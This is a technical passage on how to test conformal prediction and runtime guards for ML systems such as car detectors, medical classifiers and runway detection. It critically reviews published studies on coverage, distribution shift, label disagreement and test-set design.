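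Coverage also doesn't measure how often a guard would miss an error. The networks' top label was right for about 99% of the test images, and none of the prediction sets contained more than one label, so most sets that missed the true label were empty. At the 95% level, about 5% of all sets must have been empty, and at most about 1% can have contained a wrong label. A guard can catch an empty set and pass the image to a person, but it can't detect a set with a wrong label, so engineers should count those sets separately.

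### Searching for groups with low coverage

Coverage can be good on average but poor for a particular group, and no useful method can rule this out in advance without further assumptions. Engineers can look for such groups by measuring coverage separately on, say, night images or images of cyclists, but the results are unreliable for small groups. With 50 test images and a true coverage of 90%, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 4.2 percentage points. If engineers check 20 groups of this size, the lowest result will typically be about 82% by chance alone. They should measure a suspicious group again on fresh images before drawing conclusions.

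Measuring coverage by group also reveals problems only in the groups that someone thought to define. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier on the test data to predict from each input whether the prediction set contains the true answer. If coverage were 90% for every input, no classifier could do better than giving every example a 90% chance. If the classifier does better than that on examples it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that coverage varies. To use all the test data, they split it into several parts and test each part with a classifier trained on the others.

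They call the result the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. In the version they recommend, the classifier only predicts whether coverage for an input is above or below 90%. If it predicts "above", a hit counts +0.1 and a miss −0.9. If it predicts "below", a hit counts −0.1 and a miss +0.9. The average of these numbers estimates how far an input's coverage is from 90% on average.

For the car with 95% coverage by day and 70% by night, a perfect classifier would give 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. If the classifier recognised only half of the night images, it would give 4 points. Apart from sampling error, a weak classifier can only lower the result, so the ERT is a lower bound. A high value is good evidence of uneven coverage, but a low value may only mean that the classifier missed it.

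Braun and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight input variables, only one of which affected how noisy the answer was. Prediction intervals of equal width cover too little where the noise is large, and their true coverage deviated from 90% by 9.8 points on average. With 1,500 test examples, the ERT was 9.1 points. For ideal intervals, with 90% coverage everywhere, the ERT was −0.5 points, practically zero.

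Two older measures did worse on the same data. One clusters similar inputs and averages how far each group's coverage is from 90%. It gave 1.6 points for the equal-width intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The other searches for the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage. That coverage was 74% for the equal-width intervals and 79% for the ideal ones, so the measure raised a false alarm about the ideal intervals.

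The choice of classifier also matters on real data. On eight public datasets, LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, recovered on average 69% of the largest deviation that any method found, compared with 34% for clustering. These datasets were tables of numbers and categories. For images, Braun and colleagues recommend a strong image classifier but did not test one.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a classifier trained on hits and misses, but treats its output as an estimate of coverage for each input. The output is first adjusted so that, among inputs with an estimate of 80%, about 80% are hits. The paper then reports the share of inputs whose coverage is below the target and the average shortfall among those inputs. For the car, ideal estimates would give a share of 20% and a shortfall of 20 points. These two figures are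 more useful to a guard's designer than a single average.

Zhou and colleagues' overall index averages the absolute difference between the coverage estimates and the target. This average can't be negative, so random errors in the estimates push it up even when coverage is uniform. They prove that the index approaches its true value as the data grow, but with a small test set, a positive index is weaker evidence of uneven coverage than a positive ERT. Neither method can detect a coverage problem in conditions missing from the test set, such as snow.

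### When experts disagree about the label

A coverage test assumes that the labels are right. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using smear tests from a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled each of 438 test tiles, small images cut from 25 microscope slides, as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

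The researchers combined three neural networks with three nonconformity scores and took the majority label as the truth. With a target of 95%, coverage ranged from 89% to 98%. They also compared each prediction set with all the labels that the four experts had given the tile. The two sets were identical in only about a third of cases. At the 95% target, the prediction sets contained on average 68% to 79% of the experts' labels, depending on the network and the score.

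Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates how well the method performs. That is fair if a doctor reads the set as a list of reasonable diagnoses. But it doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies to a single label per tile and not to the range of labels experts might give.

The selection of tiles matters more for the guarantee. The researchers kept only tiles on which at least two experts agreed, which removed about a sixth of the original 7,119. The measured coverage therefore applies to tiles like these, but a clinic also has to deal with the rest.

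The lowest result, 89%, came from one network with the simplest score, one minus the probability of the label. With 1,441 calibration tiles and 438 test tiles, the combined standard deviation would be 1.2 points if all tiles were independent, so the 6-point shortfall would be five standard deviations. It would still be about three if tiles from the same slide had a correlation of 0.1.

Unlike the shortfall in the blood cell study, this one is hard to attribute to chance. High-grade lesions made up 9% of the test tiles but less than 4% of the calibration tiles. A fixed group of four experts labelled all the test tiles, while participation varied for the other tiles. Either difference could break exchangeability, but the coverage figure alone does not show what caused the shortfall.

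A coverage test can reveal a difference between calibration labels and test labels, but not a mistake that both share. If the people who label the car's images always mark riders of electric scooters as cyclists, "cyclist" counts as the correct label in both calibration and testing. Coverage will look correct even if the sets for these riders never contain "pedestrian", the label that the traffic rules require. To find such mistakes, engineers need a second source of labels, such as independent annotators or a different sensor.

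### Frames from the same journey

The test also assumes that its examples are independent, which frames from the same video are not. For *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues collected 1,395 images from 25 videos of French railway lines, filmed from the driver's point of view, and left at least three seconds between images to limit dependence. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. Their method adds a margin to each predicted box so that it contains the whole signal. For a target of 90%, coverage was 92.1% with a margin in pixels and 89.4% with a margin proportional to the size of the box.

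These figures count only the signals the detector found. A larger study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), also counted missed signals. One version of YOLO, used without further training, had 93% to 96% coverage on the signals it found. Once missed signals were counted too, no margin was large enough to reach the target, because a missed signal has no box to enlarge. A detector's high coverage therefore means little without the share of objects it missed.

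The larger study used 3,414 images from 41 videos, spaced at least five seconds apart so that different images would not show the same signal. For detectors without further training, it used 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. The spacing removes near-copies but does not make the images independent. At 100 km/h a train covers about 140 metres in five seconds, so the next image still has the same weather, camera and dirt on the windscreen. A few of the lines also share stretches of track, mainly around the large Paris stations, so different videos can show the same place.

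How engineers split such data determines what they measure. If they shuffle the images first, nearly every journey will have images in both the calibration set and the test set. The rank argument then holds, and the test measures coverage on further images from the same journeys. But a railway needs to know the coverage on the next journey, so engineers have to put all the images from a journey in the same set, as Mehmood and colleagues did with their patients.

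Splitting by journey or patient weakens the proof of coverage, which assumes that calibration and test data are exchangeable. Mehmood and colleagues write that their calibration images satisfy this assumption because the images were not used to train or choose the model. That separation is necessary but not sufficient, because images from six patients are not exchangeable with an image from a seventh, just as frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from another.

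Engineers can make the proof apply again by picking one image at random from each calibration patient, provided that the patients themselves are exchangeable. This shrinks the calibration set to six images, and using the largest of six scores as the threshold guarantees only 6/7 coverage, or about 86%. Guaranteeing 95% would require at least 19 patients. Using all the images gives a steadier threshold, but the evidence for its coverage on a new patient then comes from the held-out test instead of the proof.

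A test on data split by journey should report coverage for each journey as well as the average. If 20 test journeys have equally many images, an average of 90% could mean that coverage was close to 90% on every journey, or that it was 97% on 18 journeys and 27% on the other two.

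## Why the model's validation data is not enough

Engineers validate a model on data that represents its expected use, to estimate how often it will be right. For the car's detector, that means images of the roads, weather and traffic they built it for. These images are a poor test of the confidence measure because they usually come from the same collection as the calibration images, so they satisfy exchangeability, the assumption that the test should challenge. Splitting them by journey makes the test stricter, but it still won't cover snow if the collection has none. A good detector also makes few errors on these images, which leaves few chances to check whether the guard catches errors, its main purpose.

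Bloomfield and colleagues give no numbers for how much test data a confidence measure needs. A standard formula supplies some.

### Counting errors instead of images

Suppose the detector is right on 99% of images and the engineers want to estimate its accuracy to within one percentage point. At 95% confidence, estimating a proportion p with a margin of error e takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e² independent examples, or about 380 images in this case.

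Now suppose the guard catches 90% of the detector's errors and the engineers want to estimate this figure to within five percentage points. The same formula gives about 140 examples, but each must be an image the detector gets wrong. If the detector errs on 1% of images, the engineers must label about 14,000 images to find 140 errors. That is 37 times as many images as before, and the margin of error is five times as wide. With a better detector that errs on only 0.1% of images, they would need about 140,000.

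The 380 validation images would contain only about four errors. A guard that catches half of all errors has a one in sixteen chance of catching all four, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence. The same images are enough to measure false alarms, because the detector gets about 376 of them right. If the guard wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, that sample is large enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. Coverage also takes fewer images to measure than the share of errors caught, because every image counts toward it.

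Engineers can find errors faster by testing the detector in conditions where it performs badly. If it errs on a fifth of images taken in fog, 700 of them yield 140 errors. But the guard may catch a different share of errors in fog than elsewhere, so the engineers need errors from many conditions.

### What to put in the test set

The test set should still include a sample of ordinary use, to measure false alarms and to check coverage where the assumption holds. The engineers then add several kinds of input that the model's validation data contains rarely or not at all:

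- errors of the model, such as images in which the detector labelled a wheelchair user as a cyclist
- inputs near the edge of the permitted conditions, such as rain just below and just above the heaviest rain in which the car may drive itself
- graded degradations, such as one street scene with more and more blur
- new conditions, such as snow for a detector that engineers trained and calibrated without it
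- groups of unfamiliar inputs that resemble one another, such as a hundred images of the same carnival procession

Handover logs are a bad source of model errors because they record only the errors the guard caught. Engineers should collect errors regardless of the confidence value, for example by labelling a random sample of journeys.

The edge of the permitted conditions matters because, as Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, a confidence measure usually has to be reliable over a wider range of inputs than the model. If the car's detector only has to recognise pedestrians up to 50 metres away, its confidence measure must still give sensible values at 80 metres, where the detector may be wrong. Sicking and colleagues recommend concentrating the test data on safety-critical scenes and on transitions out of the training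 data. A test can vary one property at a time, such as a pedestrian's distance or how much of the body is hidden, and check whether confidence falls as errors become more common.

Graded degradations serve a similar purpose. The detector may still be correct under slight blur, and extreme blur is easy to detect. The dangerous range is in between, where the detector already makes mistakes but the guard still classifies the image as normal.

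If the guard adds new inputs to its reference data as it runs, a few similar inputs, such as costumed figures, make the next one look ordinary. Engineers have to present the images in sequence, because testing each one separately against the original reference data would not reveal this problem. A guard with fixed reference data does not have it.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tests another kind of input, images whose correct label is unclear. For the car, this could be a person pushing a bicycle. The study compared 16 guards on images of handwritten digits and clothing that were ambiguous, corrupted, invalid or deliberately altered to mislead the model. Different guards did well on different kinds of image, and the study concludes that developers need several diverse guards to handle them all.

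An average over all kinds of input can hide such differences. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It scored each monitor on how well it separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, where 100 is perfect, 50 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the monitor rated every familiar image as stranger than every unfamiliar one. A monitor called GradNorm had the best score on noisy images, 89, but scored 0 on images with inverted colours. Its average over the five kinds of image in the main comparison was 54, so an engineer who saw only the average might think GradNorm was useless on all of them. Engineers should therefore report results for each kind of input separately.

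### From stress tests to expected use

A test set with many difficult images exaggerates how often the guard will fail in use. Engineers can correct for this with an operational profile, which lists the conditions of use and how often each arises. They might compile the car's profile from weather records and logs of earlier journeys. Suppose they test 1,000 randomly chosen images from each of three conditions and get these results:

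| Condition | Share of use | Detector errors | Errors the guard missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 20 | 2 |
| Night | 18% | 50 | 10 |
| Fog | 2% | 200 | 60 |

The guard missed 72 errors in 3,000 images, so the remaining error rate in the test is 2.4%. To estimate the rate in use, the engineers multiply each condition's rate by its share of use and add the results: 0.80 × 0.2% + 0.18 × 1% + 0.02 × 6% = 0.46%. They can use the same test results for a foggier region. If fog makes up 10% of driving there and clear days 72%, the estimate is 0.92%.

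The share of errors caught should be weighted by each condition's share of the errors in use. In use, the detector errs on 2.9% of images and the guard misses errors on 0.46% of images, so the guard catches 84% of errors. The 73% it caught in the test is too low an estimate. Weighting its results for the three conditions (90%, 80% and 70%) by share of use gives 88%, which is too high because fog accounts for far more of the errors than of the driving.

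Testing equal numbers of images from each condition barely reduces overall precision in this example. The standard deviation of the remaining error rate is 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.12 if the engineers had chosen the 3,000 images in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use. But a proportional sample would contain only 60 fog images, and the standard deviation for fog would rise from 0.75 to 3.1 points.

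Reweighting corrects only for how often each condition arises. If the test images show thin mist but the car drives in dense fog, the result for fog will be wrong however it is weighted. Engineers should report results separately for images they picked because the detector got them wrong, since including these with the rest would inflate the error rate for the conditions they show.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

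Many researchers have tested how well guards detect unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. These tests are convenient because the unfamiliar inputs can be images from a second dataset. But *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed that a guard that does well on them can still miss many of the model's errors.

One study tested two types of neural network on three public datasets of small images, each combined with nine sets of unfamiliar images, which gave 54 scenarios. Three of the nine sets contained new kinds of object, three contained images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained images altered to mislead the network. The researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. With new kinds of object,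 the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It did worse on the other sets.

A detector that flags every image of an unfamiliar object, and no others, still misses the network's errors on familiar images. Suppose a network is right on 93% of 10,000 familiar images and necessarily wrong on 10,000 images of objects for which it has no label. The detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only 1% of the images on the road show such objects, the same detector catches 100 of every 793 errors, or about 13%. Testing on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images therefore makes the detector look far more useful than it would be on the road.

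A guard that rejects unfamiliar inputs also rejects correct answers. In one example from the study, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the task. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which checks whether the network's internal values lie within the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not similarly stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. They recommend judging monitors by whether they reject wrong answers, using tests that include unfamiliar inputs. The experiments used small images and networks that are now old, but the argument applies to any model that makes errors on familiar data.

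### Guards for a landing aircraft

Several of the same researchers later tested this approach on a safety-critical task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). They used a small version of YOLO. The main test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its bounding box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there.

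They compared three guards. One checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the limits of a permitted approach. Another compared the brightness, colour saturation and two other properties of the image with their ranges in the training data. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The results, as percentages of all images, were:

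| Guard | Errors remaining | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Permitted approach | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three guards together caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the guards complement each other, because their individual gains nearly add up. This is limited evidence that the guards are useful, because the same would be true of guards that rejected images at random, if they mostly rejected different images.

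The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard for permitted approaches, which is meant to reject images outside the limits even if the network gets them right. The guard for internal values did best compared with chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting about 11% of images.

That guard did much worse on degraded images. The researchers applied five kinds of degradation, each at three levels, to all the test images. At the strongest noise level, the network failed on 82% of images. The guard caught only 6% of these errors and rejected 46% of the correct answers. This is probably because it examines the internal values behind each box the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network finds no runway. The guard for image properties caught every error on noisy images, but only by rejecting nearly every image.

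The test also needs intermediate levels, because the strongest level doesn't always leave the most errors. With the guards for image properties and internal values both in use, a blur that imitates frosted glass left errors on 18% of images at the lowest level, 28% at the middle level and 10% at the highest.

Dario and colleagues consider the guards' false-alarm rate too high for safety-critical use. The network's accuracy on its validation data would not have shown any of this.

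### What published guidance asks for

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue of requirements for developers and auditors of AI systems, published by the Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis in Germany. It requires developers to test a confidence measure on data that they used for neither training nor calibration. If the measure is also meant to detect inputs outside the intended use, they should test it on such inputs too. They have to state which unfamiliar inputs the measure should detect and show how fully the test data covers them. If they cannot specify these inputs completely, they should add other datasets, preferably from a related application.

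Developers must also document any changes they made to the test data or the guard after poor results, because a guard repeatedly adjusted to the same test data looks better than it is. If low confidence triggers a response such as a handover, developers must deliberately trigger that response in real-world tests. The catalogue does not exempt systems in controlled settings, since unexpected things can happen there too, and it gives the example of a person turning up on a conveyor belt.

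The catalogue sets no minimum number of errors or conditions. Developers choose a quality measure and a target range themselves and must justify their choice.

Sicking and colleagues describe how to turn a general requirement into test criteria, each consisting of the relevant data, a measure of quality and a threshold for passing. For example, if a car may overtake a cyclist only with high confidence of keeping a distance of one metre, the data should consist of scenes with at least one cyclist, mostly close to the car and mostly in towns. To find serious faults early, the engineers begin with technical checks, such as whether the confidence value is valid and arrives in time. They then check averages over broad data, followed by subsets and individual critical scenes, and finally run special tests for the application.

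The framework also recommends having several experts write overlapping tests independently, and hiding some test cases from developers, who could otherwise tune the confidence measure to them. No experiments back these recommendations. Maram Akila co-wrote both the framework and the Fraunhofer catalogue, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### When the list of conditions is incomplete

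Engineers cannot collect test data for conditions they have not thought of. Sicking and colleagues concede that any description of the conditions of use is "approximate and incomplete by its very nature". Results on the listed conditions are likely to be too optimistic for conditions missing from the description.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, using 24 monitors and nine kinds of difficult image for each. They chose each monitor's threshold using different sets of data, then tested the monitor on familiar images plus one kind of difficult image. The monitors did best when the threshold was chosen using familiar images and that same kind of difficult image. Adding the eight other kinds to the familiar images instead improved the results with one way of choosing the threshold and worsened them with another. When the kind of difficulty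 was not known in advance, the best option was to use familiar images alone.

The same caution applies to conformal prediction. Difficult images belong in the test set, but adding many of them to the calibration set would make it unrepresentative of ordinary use. If half the calibration images showed fog, the threshold would be too high for a car that drives mostly in clear weather, and the prediction sets would be needlessly large.

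The Fraunhofer catalogue partly answers the objection with what it calls an extrapolation test. Engineers divide their data into parts that differ in kind, for example by weather, and retrain the model without one part, such as snow. They then test whether the guard catches the new model's errors in snow, and repeat the procedure with other parts. This shows how well the guard works in conditions that played no role in building it.

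The number of conditions limits what such a test can show, however many images each contains. Suppose the engineers hold out ten conditions, one at a time. If an unforeseen condition were exchangeable with these ten, the guard would have a one in eleven chance of doing worse on it than on any of them. But the engineers know the ten because someone expected them or because they are common, so an unforeseen condition may well be stranger. The models retrained without each condition also differ from the one in the car.

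Engineers can also reduce the number of unforeseen conditions. Sicking and colleagues recommend describing the conditions of use twice, once as limits on properties such as light and distance, and once as a collection of specific scenes inside, outside and near those limits. If a scene that experts consider out of scope satisfies all the stated limits, a property is missing from the description. Algorithms can also search for inputs on which the confidence measure does badly, without a list of conditions. Engineers can artificially produce rare conditions that experts foresee.

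Even an incomplete list of conditions is useful if the missing ones are rare enough. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 randomly chosen road images by condition, and five conditions appear only once. The Good–Turing method, a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed, divides five by 10,000 to estimate that about 0.05% of road images show a condition absent from the sample. Even if the guard missed an error on every such image, the remaining error rate in the earlier example would rise only from 0.46% to about 0.51%. This calculation requires independent images and people who notice when a condition is new. It is also of little help when the permitted error rate is very low. If the car may make at most one undetected error in 100,000 images, unforeseen conditions that appear in 0.05% of images could cause up to 50.

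## Experiments on shifted and external data

Engineers can test exchangeability by calibrating on one population and measuring coverage on another, such as patients from a different hospital or orders from a later year. Unlike a random split of one dataset, this test can reveal that exchangeability fails.

### Seven experiments

Five of the experiments are medical. Eniolade (2026, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in Vellore, India, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*) sorted pancreatic tumours into two subtypes by gene activity, using two public collections, CPTAC and TCGA. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026, *Reliability-Audited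 Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage*) moved from images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, to smartphone photographs.

In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. They calibrated on an Indian dataset, APTOS, and tested on others, including Messidor-2. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) looked for tumour tissue in small images cut from microscope slides. They calibrated on slides from three clinics and tested on slides from two others.

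The remaining two experiments involve business data and language models. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) predicted details of sales orders during the COVID-19 pandemic with models trained on earlier orders. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics and tested it on harder subjects.

| Study | Calibrated on | Tested on | Target | Coverage at source | Coverage on new data |
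|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eniolade | 60 patients, India | 97 patients, Boston | 90% | 80–98% | 21–25% |
| Yasar and colleagues | CPTAC (140 tumours in all) | TCGA, 150 tumours | 95% | – | 78–85% |
| Hasan and colleagues | APTOS, 366 images | Messidor-2, 1,744 images | 90% | about 90% | 63–68% |
| Shakir and colleagues | dermatoscope images (11,259 in all) | 1,376 smartphone images | 90% | 90.4% | 84.2% |
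| Mehrtens and colleagues | 1,000 images, three clinics | images from two other clinics | several levels | on target | below target |
| Lee | 35,737 or 146,948 records, early 2020 | 88,942 or 402,855 records, after July 2020 | 90% | 84–99.9% | 12–99.9% |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | 200 school mathematics problems | 200–400 questions from each of three other sets | 88% | 87.9% | 70–84% |

Each range in the table covers different models, methods or tasks within one study. Mehrtens and colleagues plotted their results as curves without giving numerical values. Coverage on new data missed the target in every case except one of Lee's eight tasks. But researchers tend to choose such pairs of datasets because they expect a shift, so the table does not show how often guarantees fail in practice. Eniolade calls the Boston test a deliberate stress test, not a validation for clinical use.

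### What a guard would have noticed

Many of the failures in the kidney study gave no warning. Logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, both had about 23% coverage in Boston. Logistic regression gave every patient exactly one label, which was wrong for 76% of patients. Checking the size of the prediction set would have caught none of these errors. XGBoost returned an empty set for 53% of patients. A size check could have flagged them for referral to a doctor, but 25% of all patients would still have received a single wrong label.

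Logistic regression had a coverage of 23.7%, the same as the share of the Boston patients who had kidney disease. Predicting kidney disease for every patient would have given the same coverage.

In the skin study, the average prediction set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels on the new images, and the share of sets with a single label fell from 51% to 26%, but coverage still dropped below 90%. Shakir and colleagues also built a guard that combined set size with three other signs of uncertainty. It accepted 32% of the dermatoscope images, of which 2.1% were misclassified, and 11.5% of the smartphone images, of which 7.0% were misclassified. Accepted errors therefore made up about 0.7% of all dermatoscope images and 0.8% of all smartphone images. The guard remained fairly safe on the smartphone images, but it referred nearly nine in ten of them to a specialist.

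### Separating the causes

A second population usually differs from the first in several ways. In the kidney study, 62.5% of the Indian patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 measurements the models used, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from India. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

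Logistic regression had only 80% coverage in the Indian results. Eniolade attributes this to its poorly calibrated probabilities, but the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the probabilities. Chance could plausibly explain the shortfall of almost 10 percentage points, which is just under two standard deviations. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, the combined standard deviation of measured coverage is 5.3 points.

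Mehrtens and colleagues isolated one cause of incorrect coverage by resampling images from the original clinics to change only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue. This change alone made coverage deviate from the target.

Shakir and colleagues had computed a separate threshold for each diagnosis to protect their method against changes in the mix of diagnoses. Moles fell from 70% of images to 18%, while basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, rose from 5% to 61%. Separate thresholds should keep coverage at 90% under such a change if the images of each diagnosis stay the same, so the drop to 84.2% suggests that the images changed too. But coverage on the smartphone images had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across five training runs. A test of a single network could easily have shown almost no drop, or a drop twice as large.

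The eye study also suggests that coverage can fall for reasons other than a change in the mix of cases. Coverage fell by more than 20 points on Messidor-2, even though its mix of grades is similar to that of APTOS (58% of its images show no disease, compared with 49% of the APTOS training images). Differences in cameras, patients or grading probably account for most of this drop. In another dataset, IDRiD, severe disease was more than three times as common as in APTOS. Hasan and colleagues found that coverage on IDRiD fell most for severe cases, which are the most dangerous to miss.

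### When two populations look alike

The pancreatic cancer study shows that coverage can fall short even when two populations are hard to tell apart. Yasar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish CPTAC from TCGA tumours using the 50 genes that define the subtypes. It scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four conformal methods still fell short of the 95% coverage target by about 10 percentage points or more.

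One method gave more weight to calibration tumours that resembled those in TCGA, but its coverage was 84.7%, the same as without the weights. TCGA contained more borderline cases, which may explain some of the loss of coverage. The median difference between a tumour's scores for the two subtypes was 0.39 in TCGA, compared with 0.61 in CPTAC.

The small calibration set is another possible cause. Two of the methods used a separate threshold for each subtype, and the rarer subtype had only nine calibration examples. A threshold set at the largest of nine scores guarantees only 90% coverage, so these methods could not guarantee 95% even without a shift. When Yasar and colleagues increased the nine examples to 30, coverage rose to 93.3%, but the method gave no single answer for a fifth of the tumours.

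They still attribute the low coverage to the shift, because the larger calibration set gave only 82.0% coverage for a target of 90% and 76.7% for a target of 80%. With so few examples, coverage at the 90% target has a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, so the 8-point shortfall there is about two standard deviations. The shift is a likely cause, but these figures alone do not prove it.

### Predicting which models will fail

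Lee investigated whether engineers could predict which models will lose coverage, which would tell them where to spend their effort. The experiment used eight tasks from a supply-chain benchmark, and in each task the models predict one field of a sales order. Each task had 50 models, trained with different random seeds on records from before February 2020. Lee calibrated them on the first half of the records from February to July 2020 and tested them on records from after July.

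Coverage on the second half of the February-to-July records was between 84% and 99.9%. After July, it fell by amounts that differed enormously between tasks:

| Field to predict | Possible labels | Top feature's share of importance | Loss of coverage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 48.8% | 18.5 |
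| Sales group | 459 | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 23.7% | 8.5 |

Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks. One trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and it scored above 99.9% every time. Another, the population stability index, compares how often values fall into each range. Its alarms mean little because Lee set the alarm level at 0.002, when the usual level is 0.1. No detector's output had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. This fits the theory, in which a change in the inputs matters only if it changes the scores. The classifier also could not rank the tasks because its results were close to the maximum on all of them.

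Lee's alternative measures how much a model relies on a single feature. It uses SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from individual features. To compute the concentration, engineers average the size of each feature's contribution over many records, then divide the largest average by the sum of all the averages. If three features have average contributions of 5, 3 and 2, the concentration is 50%. Engineers can compute this before deployment, without data from the new period.

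The rank correlation between concentration and loss of coverage was 0.83. The two columns in the table follow nearly the same order, apart from the sales office, which ranks fifth for concentration and last for loss of coverage.

### How far eight tasks can support the claim

Lee's correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 1.00. Lee tried five ways of measuring concentration, and only the top feature's share gave a significant result. Correcting for the five attempts raises the p-value from 0.010 to 0.050.

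The number of possible labels predicts the loss almost as well, with a correlation of 0.74. When Lee controlled for it, the correlation for concentration fell to 0.63 and was no longer significant. The comparison with shift detectors is also weak because there are only eight tasks. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.19 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data do not rule out that the detectors are useful.

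Lee used LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The correlation was lower with random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43). Lee attributes this to LightGBM reinforcing its dependence on one feature, but with only eight tasks, the differences could also be due to chance.

Adding eight tasks from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85 across all 16. Four of the added datasets have no real shift, so their models were not expected to lose coverage. These four also happened to have low concentration, which strengthens the correlation without testing the claim. On the four with real shifts, Lee's rule of flagging any concentration above 40% caught one model that lost 82 points of coverage and correctly passed two others, but missed one that lost 16 points on average.

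The measure is still reasonable in principle. Concentration shows how much worse a model would perform if its main feature stopped being informative, but not whether that will happen. The models for shipping conditions and sales group relied mainly on the order's document number, and only 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and the test records. An engineer who looked up the main feature would have had good reason to worry, because new orders have new numbers. The sales office model relied on the sales organisation, whose values mostly stayed the same, and its performance dropped by almost nothing.

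A model below the 40% limit isn't necessarily safe either. Lee calls a loss of less than 20 points robust, but coverage for the plant task fell to 81.4%, so its error rate was nearly twice the chosen 10%.

On the tasks with the three worst failures, the models became more confident after July while coverage fell sharply, so a check for falling confidence would have missed these failures.

### Coverage above its lower bound

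Fayyazi and colleagues compared measured coverage with the lower bound from the total variation distance. They studied GRPO, which trains a language model by generating a group of answers to each problem and rewarding the better ones. Their version, C-GRPO, uses prediction sets to decide how many answers to generate. An answer gets a high nonconformity score if the model gives other answers more often, and the highest possible if the model never gives it.

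After calibration on school mathematics with a target of 88%, coverage was 83.6% on algebra (lower bound 81.5%), 76.8% on a broader set of mathematics problems (72.5%) and 70.4% on graduate-level science (58.5%). The error rate on the science questions was therefore almost 30%, about two and a half times the chosen 12%. Fayyazi and colleagues still take the results as a sign of robustness, because coverage stayed above the lower bound each time.

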